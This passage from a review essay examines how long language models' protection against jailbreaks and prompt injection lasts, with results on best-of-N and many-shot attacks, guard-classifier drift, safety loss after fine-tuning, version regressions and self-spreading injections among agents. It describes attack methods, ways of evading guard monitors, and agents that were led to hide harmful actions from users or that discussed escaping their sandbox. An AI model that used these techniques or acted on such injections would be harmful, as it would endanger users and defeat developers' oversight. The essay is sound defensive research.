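Here a and b are constants fitted for each model. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor, which is about one half for the Claude figures above. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. If the law held indefinitely, attacks would eventually succeed for every request, but each further reduction by that factor would take ten times as many attempts.

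A power law can arise just from averaging over requests of different difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the probability of an attempt succeeding varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. When this probability is close to zero for many requests, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed falls as a power of the number of attempts.

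Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In experiments with 400 harmful requests on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Part of this rise occurs because Biroli tracks the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. Under the older law, the exponent for that share would also rise at first, but it should then settle at b, which is roughly 0.3 for the Claude figures and far below the exponent Biroli found at several hundred attempts.

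Biroli's alternative model gives each request a barrier E, and each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). The barriers roughly follow a bell curve, which implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so a very persistent attacker succeeds on more requests than the power law predicts. Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 attempts, then used them to predict how many requests would still not have succeeded after up to 10,000. The barrier model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model on the two language models tested.

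The study's success rates are much less reliable than its curve. In a human audit of one model, only 14 percent of the replies that the main automated judge had counted as jailbreaks were harmful. The exponent still kept rising with a stricter judge, which people agreed with 79 percent of the time. The study tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and no guard classifier. Most of the attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outsider can't do to a commercial model, although a check with altered text gave similar results.

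The two sides disagree about how quickly further attempts succeed on the remaining requests. This matters mainly when a developer uses a small test to predict the results of a large attack. Neither side's results look like all-or-nothing protection, which would make the success rate level off below 100 percent. Some of the curves in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* do level off, but this is because the program stopped trying a request once the automated judge reported a success. When people later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though it had not used up its 10,000 attempts. Under the stricter labels in Biroli's study, no attempt succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 requests. Those requests could be fully protected or could need more attempts, and no finite test can show which.

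Protection against a particular wording can still be close to all-or-nothing. When Hughes and colleagues resent altered requests that had worked once, they worked again only about 30 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words, most either kept working or kept failing. The attack was still effective at that setting because the program could try other wordings. Changing the wording also helped more than repeating the same request. In 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unchanged ones on the three text models compared.

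Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of replies will report at least one false success for 63 percent of requests after 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the success rate for repeating unchanged requests fell from 100 percent when any reply without a stock refusal counted to 50 percent under a stricter automated judge and about 42 percent in an informal manual review. Even at the lowest rate, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

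### More examples in a single prompt

An attacker can also increase the dose within one attempt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks the real question at the end. On several tasks, Claude 2.0 resisted the attack when it contained 5 examples and consistently gave in when it contained 256. The effect of n examples followed this curve:

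−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side measures the model's resistance, averaged over many questions, and falls as a harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets how high the resistance starts. The exponent α determines how quickly further examples reduce it, and K is the resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds. For lasting protection, training would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

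Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies to attacks with up to 10 examples, then tested them on attacks with up to 30. C rose, but α and K hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 had the same result. If training multiplies C by r, the attacker can cancel the effect by multiplying the number of examples by r^(1/α). If α is 0.5, doubling C means the attack needs four times as many examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary of the research, describes the training as having "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

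Anil and colleagues accept that a long enough delay could be enough in practice for models with a limited context window. But some models' windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more by spring 2024. Combining the attack with another jailbreak also lowers C, which undoes some of the benefit of training.

It may be hard to change α without making the model less useful. Models also learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, and their performance on those tasks follows the same kind of curve. If one mechanism is responsible for both, weakening it would make the model worse at following a user's examples. Larger models tended to have a higher α, so attacks on them needed fewer examples to succeed. These results are less hopeful than those of Fu and colleagues, who found that training on short optimised strings protected models against much longer ones.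 The results may differ because a model learns from a long list of examples but not from a meaningless string.

Changing the prompt worked much better than training. In one test with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54 percent. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

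Other kinds of training may do more than shift the curve. In a LessWrong discussion of *best of n jailbreaking*, a commenter points out that the Circuit Breakers defence slightly changed the exponent for repeated attempts, unlike the training against many-shot attacks. Even so, 10,000 attempts still succeeded on 52 percent of requests, compared with 94 percent for an ordinary Llama model.

### What it costs to break a model

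If a determined attacker usually gets through eventually, the time and effort required may be a better measure of protection than the success rate. AISI reported that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The jailbreaks its testers found extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. An attacker who finds one can then ask many questions without repeating the work.

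The comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse, which developers defend against especially heavily. AISI found that some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Progress was also slower for open-weight models, whose users can easily remove the refusal training. The comparison also doesn't measure how long a beginner would take, which AISI expects to be far longer, or whether a beginner could use the answers.

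The hours an expert needs to break a model also become a less meaningful measure of its protection if a program can do the work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an attack mainly requires computing power and access to the model, which are easier to buy than a skilled tester's time.

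More recently, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers did not get reliable help from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures for those two are only minimum costs, and a larger budget or a better method might have succeeded.

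The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a model's safeguards will fail on a single attempt. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon in tests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. The true numbers would be higher if some requests are much harder than others, and lower if the attacker learns from the replies.

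### How much an attacker gains

None of these measures takes account of how much harm a successful jailbreak could do. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores for four things:

- *Capability gain:* how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
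- *Breadth:* how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization:* how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability:* how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically at level 0. For other jailbreaks, the combined score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise this minimum, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

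Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one used for software flaws. Its factors include the scope of a jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale is an early draft and covers only cyberattacks.

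Anthropic's last two categories, discoverability and ease of weaponization, show why requiring many attempts may protect a model only temporarily. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, but gets the full score once someone has published it. Ease of weaponization depends on human effort, so an attack that needs thousands of attempts could still score highly if a program makes them all.

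## How long does the protection last?

If nobody retrains a model, it will resist a given attack as well in five years as it does today. Its protection can still become less useful if the attacks in circulation change, or if someone modifies the model in a way that weakens the protection.

### When the attacks change

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of attack drift. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless queries are real ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online communities such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers checked these by hand.

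The other 3,000 are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. They used archived vote counts to estimate which prompts people would have used each day. They drew ten prompts a day, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and attached a different harmful request to each.

A guard classifier trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. That is a large relative increase, but the guard still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks, so this kind of protection wears off slowly.

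Retraining the guard every week nearly eliminated the loss, and it needed no new human labels:

1. People label the first month of queries, and the guard trains on them.
2. Over the next week, the guard itself labels each new query as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. The researchers add these queries to the training data, treating the guard's labels as correct, and retrain it on everything so far.
4. The new guard labels the following week's queries, and so on.

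With the threshold set to flag 0.1 percent of harmless queries by mistake, the guard that was never retrained missed about 4 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period. The guard retrained on its own labels missed 0.3 percent, the same as one retrained on correct labels.

A guard classifier can learn from its own labels because most new jailbreaks borrow heavily from older ones. The guard recognises the familiar parts of a new prompt and labels it correctly, and training on the whole prompt then teaches it the unfamiliar parts. The next variant may share only those newer parts, but the guard has already trained on them. It therefore only has to recognise attacks that are a week newer than its training data.

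If an attack technique is wholly new, the guard finds no familiar parts in it and labels it harmless, and retraining on that label teaches the guard to treat similar prompts as harmless. Starting with too few human labels can cause a similar problem. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, and allowed 1 percent false alarms, the guard retrained on its own labels caught 97.5 percent of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98 percent caught by a guard that was never retrained. A guard retrained on correct labels caught 99.8 percent.

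### Recognising an attack by its effects

To catch new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests what a prompt does rather than how it looks. If a model has given a harmful reply, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. It then replaces that request with each of ten others, which cover ten different kinds of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. A reusable jailbreak should work for many of them, so the monitor raises an alarm if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm. In the same way, doctors can notice a new disease from its symptoms before there is a test for it.

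The researchers tried both systems on two automated attacks that were not in the data. The self-taught guard caught 10 percent of the prompts that had produced harmful replies in one attack and 14 percent in the other. The behaviour-based monitor caught 51 and 79 percent.

The monitor did worse than the guard on the ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 95.9 percent of those that had produced harmful replies and raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless queries. Piet and colleagues think this false alarm rate is too high for the monitor to retrain the guard automatically. They suggest that analysts use the monitor to find new kinds of attack and then add examples to the guard's training data. The monitor also detects an attack only after it has worked, so it can't protect the first victim.

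The figures probably overstate how well the self-taught guard works. The data consist of 3,000 draws from 76 prompts, so many of the "new" jailbreaks were old ones with a different request attached. The data also leave out multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks written for a single purpose.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the guard or try to get around it. The drift they measured came from people sharing whatever worked on the chatbots of 2023, so a guard that attackers are trying to evade could become outdated much faster. Attackers who knew that the guard learned from its own labels might also feed it misleading examples, which is one reason Sangfor has people confirm each new threat.

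Harmless queries change too. A developer usually sets a guard's threshold by testing the guard on a sample of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold may produce a very different rate of false alarms on real traffic. A guard can therefore become worse for users even if it catches as many attacks as before.

Developers may not notice when a guard has become outdated. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a monitor that checks for unusual changes in a guard's scores. Strings optimised against one guard made its scores look like those for safe text, so the monitor had nothing unusual to detect. The same strings raised the scores of a second guard, Llama Guard, and the monitor detected this in 14 of 40 runs, although all 14 detections came from the same 22 examples. Running a second guard may therefore help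 developers notice that attackers have found a way past the first.

### When someone retrains the model

Later training adjusts the same weights that hold the protection, and can unintentionally weaken it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). Researchers have since confirmed that models can lose some of their safety training after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026).

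That paper also lists several proposed explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply, so a small change there can undo it. Its effects may depend on a small share of the weights. A model also learns from far more text before safety training than during it, so further training may pull it back towards its earlier behaviour.

Some harmless data reduce a model's safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers made a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in its internal representations. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore make it less safe without including anything objectionable in the data.

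Changes other than fine-tuning can also have this effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that update themselves, warns that training for one task may change what a model refuses in others. Developers also combine adapters, small sets of extra weights that each add a skill. Even if each adapter passed its safety tests, those results may not hold once several are merged.

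Most of this research is about whether a model still refuses harmful requests in general, which is closer to innate immunity. It doesn't show how quickly a model would lose what it had learned about a particular attack family.

### Model immunization

Some researchers have tried to make the protection resistant to retraining. They call this model immunization, although the threat is harmful fine-tuning by someone who has downloaded the weights, not a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Before releasing a model, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it for a forbidden purpose, then adjusts the weights so the simulated attacker makes little progress. The model should still be easy to fine-tune for other purposes.

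*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four such methods against attacks in which the training data, the fine-tuning settings, or the form of the initial weights differed from what the developer had expected.

Most of the tests used image models. One measured how much immunization reduced an attacker's success at training a model to imitate a particular artist's style, compared with an ordinary copy of the model. Against the expected attacker, a method called IMMA reduced success by 18 to 24 percent for five artists. When the attacker changed one routine training setting, the reduction fell to between 1 and 5 percent. Another method, MIMA, reduced success by an average of 21 percent against the expected attacker, but after the change the attacker was on average 5 percent more successful with the immunized model than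 with the ordinary one.

Li and colleagues also tested one method, CLAMP, on three small language models. After the expected kind of harmful fine-tuning, the immunized models gave harmful replies to fewer than 5 percent of test requests. When the attacker altered the training text to suit the immunized model, the rate rose to between 60 and 82 percent. On one model, the immunized copy gave harmful replies about 60 percent of the time, and the ordinary copy about 58 percent.

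Even when the developer immunized an image model using five descriptions of an artist's work instead of one, an attacker who used a different description removed much of the protection. The evidence on language models is thinner, covering one method and models of at most about two billion parameters. But the pattern is the same as with the prompt injection defences that failed once attackers adapted. In both cases, the developers had prepared for a particular attacker.

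### New versions that are weaker than old ones

A developer's own updates can also reduce protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model is somewhat less robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Using attacks that had worked on several earlier models, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0 percent of the time against Opus 4.7.

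Anthropic also used automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. The table shows the attackers' success rates when the models could reason before acting. The safeguards are mainly small detectors that read the model's internal activations.

| Setting and number of attempts | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 1 | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
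| Coding, 200 | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer, 1 | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Using a computer, 200 | 7.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% |

The computer-use results are the clearest case of lost protection, because Anthropic used the same attacker as in its Opus 4.7 tests for the previous system card. With only 14 test cases, the figures for 200 attempts are rough, but 1 success against 7 is still a big difference. Anthropic's own figures for computer use don't support its claim that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. In coding, Anthropic accepts that Opus 4.8 is slightly weaker even with safeguards, but considers it a better compromise because it raises fewer false alarms.

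The decline didn't continue in every later model. Anthropic calls the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection.

Jailbreak tests of Anthropic's models also show that protection can weaken in some areas and improve in others between versions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the source of the earlier finding that persuasion worked far better on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Across persuasion and TAP, the tree-search attack, the success rate rose from 2.7 percent on Fable 5 to 8.2 percent on Fable 5.1. But TAP's success rate on requests related to child safety fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent.

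Part of the overall rise came from Fable 5.1 replying to more prompts. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44 percent of the prompts, compared with 24 percent for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that did get a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates on both models (9.7 percent on Fable 5 and 12.1 percent on Fable 5.1), but persuasion succeeded much more often on Fable 5.1 (9.5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent on Fable 5). Franco also used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, and regards the direction of the change as more reliable than its size.

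Protection against some of the oldest techniques has lasted much better. Franco tried encodings, simple ciphers, stock role-play prompts and similar fixed tricks about 47,000 times on each of two models. They succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5. These techniques have been public for years, but Anthropic may have included them in every new model's training, so the result doesn't show that protection would last without repeated training.

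Google's open models have had a similar setback. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a program that evolves jailbreaks from six familiar strategies and either leaves the text plain or disguises it in one of five ways. It succeeded 21 percent of the time on Gemma 1, 19 percent on Gemma 2, 34 percent on Gemma 3 and 12 percent on Gemma 4. Every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for the differences to reach statistical significance. A small model judged whether responses were harmful, and a larger one agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it checked.

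Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11 percent of plain requests, about twice Gemma 2's rate, so it seems to have lost some of its general ability to refuse. Mitra suspects that adding image processing disrupted the earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also processes images, and a change in the training data or methods could explain the drop equally well.

Mitra's replays also weaken some of the evidence that models become immune to old attacks. Attacks evolved against one generation succeeded only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time on the others. This held for new attacks on old models as well as the reverse, and Gemma 1 can't have trained on attacks evolved against Gemma 4. An old attack may therefore fail on a new model simply because it was developed for a different one.

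### How developers renew the protection

OpenAI and Google now treat protection against prompt injection as something to renew continually. OpenAI uses the following process for Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent:

1. An attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond.
2. The attacker studies the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection and tries again before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for attacks that work.
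3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that the current one fails to resist.
4. It releases the new version to users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve other safeguards, such as monitoring and the agent's safety instructions.

OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do. Its attacker has the advantage of seeing the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. OpenAI can also imitate techniques it observes in real attacks and put them through the same process. It still doesn't expect to ever solve prompt injection completely, and compares the problem to online scams.

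Google collects attacks on Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, from more sources. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists the company's own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and enter it in a catalogue. A program then generates variants, some for training and some for testing.

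Google uses these variants to retrain its guard classifiers, rewrite the instructions for defences that rely on language models, and train Gemini to ignore injected instructions. It then simulates attacks on its products with and without each improved defence. This comparison can show how much each change helped, but the test is still static because the variants are prepared in advance.

For urgent threats, staff can change a setting or block a particular pattern of text, which is faster than retraining. These fixes probably protect against only a narrow range of attacks. In *Rapid Response*, text-matching rules worked well on the attacks that prompted them but much less well on variants.

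The yearly influenza vaccine is a close parallel and has a similar delay. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter around February, and manufacturers then need about six months to produce the doses. By the time people receive them, the virus may have changed.

For language models, the delay depends on which defence the developer updates. Sangfor retrained its small guard in less than a day. Piet and colleagues chose to update a separate guard because retraining a leading model is so expensive that, they note, its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Neither OpenAI nor Google says how long it usually takes to release a model trained against an attack after finding it. They also don't publish success rates before and after these updates, whereas health agencies estimate each winter how well that year's influenza vaccine worked.

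When a new strain of influenza displaces an old one, vaccine makers can drop the old one from the vaccine. But old jailbreaks stay on the internet, where anyone can try them on a new model, so AI developers have to keep the old protection while adding to it. The training data in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* grew every week for this reason, and Piet and colleagues warn that retraining on all of it could become too expensive over several years.

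## Does protecting one model protect the others?

The retraining described in the last section directly protects only the developer's own models. The fifth prediction is that it also produces something like herd immunity, making attacks on other models rarer or less successful.

### The herd immunity threshold

Epidemiologists can calculate how many people have to be immune for herd immunity to work. When everyone is susceptible, one case infects R0 others on average. Suppose that a share v of the population is immune and that people mix at random. One case then infects only

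R0 × (1 − v)

others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below one, which is true when

v > 1 − 1/R0

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. If R0 is 4, the threshold is 75 percent. For measles, the range of R0 values that Delamater and colleagues cite gives thresholds from 73 to 99.5 percent. A leaky vaccine makes the threshold harder to reach. If R0 is 4 and the vaccine blocks less than 75 percent of infections, it can't stop the outbreak even if everyone takes it.

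The calculation assumes that people catch the disease from each other. But people catch tetanus from bacteria in soil, so vaccinating one person against it doesn't protect anyone else.

Ordinary jailbreaks are like tetanus in this respect. People carry them from model to model, so protecting other models doesn't protect an unprotected one. It may even lead to more attacks on it, because a person who wants a forbidden answer usually doesn't care which model provides it and can move on to a weaker one after a refusal. An attacker who uses prompt injection against a particular victim has less choice, because the victim has already chosen the model.

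Resistance to prompt injection could still produce a weak kind of herd protection. Hidden instructions on a web page reach any agent that visits it. If nearly all agents ignore such instructions, attackers may stop planting them, which would benefit the few vulnerable agents. But this depends on what attackers think is worth their time, so there is no threshold to calculate. Planting text on a web page also takes very little effort, so attackers may continue even if few agents are vulnerable.

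### Agents that infect one another

Herd immunity becomes possible when agents pass content to each other. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent kept an album of images from its recent chats. A round of the simulation went as follows:

1. The program split the agents into random pairs, with one agent asking a question and the other answering.
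2. The asking agent chose an image from its album and sent it along with the question.
3. The answering agent replied and added the image to its own album, which dropped its oldest image if it was full.

The attacker altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and would behave harmfully when they did, then placed it in a single agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

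Gu and colleagues describe the spread with two rates. The infection rate, β, is the chance that a carrier infects the agent that answers its question. The recovery rate, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses the infection in a given round, usually because the image has dropped out of its album. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is the rate of new infections. It is divided by two because only half of the agents ask questions in any round, and the image passes only from the agent that asks to the one that answers. The second term is the rate of recoveries. If β is greater than 2γ, the two terms balance when

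c = 1 − 2γ/β

and the infection settles at that level. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out.

For example, suppose a carrier infects its partner 80 percent of the time and has a 10 percent chance of recovering each round. The infection then settles at 1 − (2 × 0.1)/0.8, or 75 percent of agents, though individual agents keep recovering and catching it again.

The level at which the infection settles equals the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. At the start of an outbreak, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R0 is β/(2γ), which is 4 in the example. Agents that are already infected can't be infected again, so they slow the spread just as immune agents would.

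According to the same equation, protecting some agents would also help the unprotected ones. In the example, the infection settled at three quarters of all agents when none was immune. If half were completely immune, it would settle at half of the unprotected agents, or 25 percent of all agents. If 75 percent were immune, the infection would disappear.

Partial protection can have this effect. If training made every agent harder to infect, so that β fell from 80 to 20 percent, each carrier would infect only one other on average and the outbreak would die out. Such a defence would be nearly useless against someone who can keep trying the same model, but it could stop an attack from spreading through a network. Attackers who adapted to the training might push β back up.

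An outbreak leaves little time to react because the number of carriers multiplies each round at first. Gu and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed to infect a given share of agents is proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact led to infection and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Any defence that lowers the infection rate β to twice the recovery rate γ would stop the spread, but they left open how to build one.

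### A cure that spreads

Protecting most of the agents in a network may be impossible if they belong to different people. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tried to get around this by making the protection contagious. They used the same kind of simulation with 128 agents and defended only four of them, about 3 percent:

1. A language model checks each defended agent's replies for harmful content.
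2. When it finds some, the defended agent makes a "cure", an image that leads to normal replies. It can make the cure by altering the infectious image or a harmless one.
3. The cure is designed to rank above the infectious image when an agent chooses what to send. Agents that receive the cure therefore tend to choose it, and so pass it on to others.

An agent is immune as long as the cure stays in its album. The oral polio vaccine can work similarly, since the weakened virus sometimes spreads from vaccinated children to people around them.

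With no defence, the infection settles at 1 − 2γ/β, as before. When cures are circulating, Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the infection falls to zero if cured agents convert infected ones more readily than infected agents convert cured ones. For the proof, they assume that agents almost never lose the infecting or curing image on their own.

In the simulations without a defence, the infection peaked at 99 to 100 percent of agents and was still at 94 to 99 percent in round 50. With four defended agents, it peaked at 55 to 78 percent and fell to 0 to 3 percent by round 50. But by round 32, 84 to 92 percent of agents had been infected at least once. The defence therefore worked more like a treatment than a vaccine, since it ended the outbreak only after most agents had been infected. Defending 16 agents instead of four lowered the peak to about 40 percent.

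The harm detector classified only about 85 percent of single replies correctly, but that was enough because the defended agents encountered the infectious image many times and so had many chances to catch it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtained a cure and altered it into a new infectious image that outranked the cure. This caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak. They argue that attackers have the harder task, because an infectious image has to outrank the cure and also cause harm, while a cure only has to outrank the infectious image. The argument is reasonable, but they tested only one way of adapting the attack. Given how many defences Nasr and colleagues broke, this is weak evidence that the cure would withstand a serious attempt to defeat it.

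Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that the cure suppresses the infection without restoring the agents. A cured agent keeps choosing the cure instead of going back to choosing among many images, and the infectious image may still be in its album. If the cure reaches every agent, they all choose the same image and their conversations become alike. Ma and colleagues measure the variety of the agents' choices as entropy, which approaches zero as the share of cured agents approaches 100 percent.

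The proof assumes that cured agents choose almost nothing except the cure, so the conclusion largely follows from the assumption. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues themselves reported that their agents tended to settle on one or two cures, which could make conversations monotonous, and that the cure couldn't fully restore information the agents had lost. In their tests, though, the quality of the agents' answers to ordinary requests recovered after the outbreak. The cure also eventually drops out of an agent's album, so the loss of variety may be less permanent than Ma and colleagues suggest.

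Their alternative is for each agent to rehearse its next few conversations privately, playing several characters. A healthy agent chooses different images and gives different answers in each role, while an infected one produces much the same output in all of them. If the agent seems to have been infected recently, it restores an earlier version of its album. Otherwise it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests the parts until it finds the infectious image. In simulations, this reduced the share of agents ever infected from over 95 percent to less than 5.5 percent. But every agent has to run these rehearsals, so the method loses the cure's main advantage, which was that only four agents needed to be defended.

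*Agent-Native Immune System* adds vaccination that wears off. It describes the change in V, the number of vaccinated agents, with this equation:

dV/dt = δVS + ηH − ωV

S is the number of susceptible agents. The term δVS represents susceptible agents that gain protection from vaccinated ones, ηH is the supply of newly made vaccines, and ωV is the loss of protection over time. Protection might decay if someone fine-tunes the underlying model or if the attacks change.

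The model is only a sketch, and *Agent-Native Immune System* reports no simulations or experiments to support it. The equations also appear to contain a mistake. Agents whose protection has worn off leave the vaccinated group but never return to the susceptible group, so they disappear from the population. If they did return, with an R0 of 4 and 10 percent of vaccinated agents losing protection each week, keeping 75 percent of agents immune would require revaccinating 7.5 percent of the whole population every week.

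Sharing vaccines between agents also makes a new kind of attack possible, because a compromised agent could distribute a malicious vaccine. *Agent-Native Immune System* proposes that agents accept only vaccines with a verified signature and that vaccines expire after a set time. The cures in *Cowpox* carry the same risk, since they spread the same way the infection did.

### Has this happened outside simulations?

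*Agent Smith*, *Cowpox* and the rehearsal method all rely on simulated agents that chat in random pairs and exchange images. Real agents are more likely to exchange emails, files and messages, and they have far more contact with some agents than with others.

*AgentWorm* is more realistic because it used unmodified software from OpenClaw, a popular system for running personal agents, on an isolated network. The attack spread along chains of up to five agents but weakened on the way, mainly because the models reworded the text they passed on. This rewording could therefore limit outbreaks among agents that communicate in ordinary language. *Mind Viruses* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find messages that would spread through normal conversation. Some worked on both models it tried, but it tested the spread over only two steps.

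Developers have found similar attacks in their own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, discovered them in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effect elsewhere. The company plans to train future models to resist this kind of copying. Outside commentators also recommend restricting which agents can write to shared files or send messages. That would lower the infection rate without making any model more resistant.

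Agents have at least had the opportunity to influence each other on the open internet. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages, apparently posted by OpenAI agents during internal testing. Some of the messages discussed how other agents could get around their restrictions, but they don't show that any agent changed its behaviour after reading them.

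None of this work estimates R0 for agents in everyday use. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether attacks would spread among them or what share would need protection.

### One attack, many models

Even if attacks don't spread by themselves, people can carry them from one model to another. How much this matters depends on whether an attack developed on one model also works on others, which researchers call transfer. The best evidence comes from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

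In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and did not reveal it in its reply to the user. For example, an agent checking someone's inbox might mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as upper limits for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and real attackers rarely can.

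They then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
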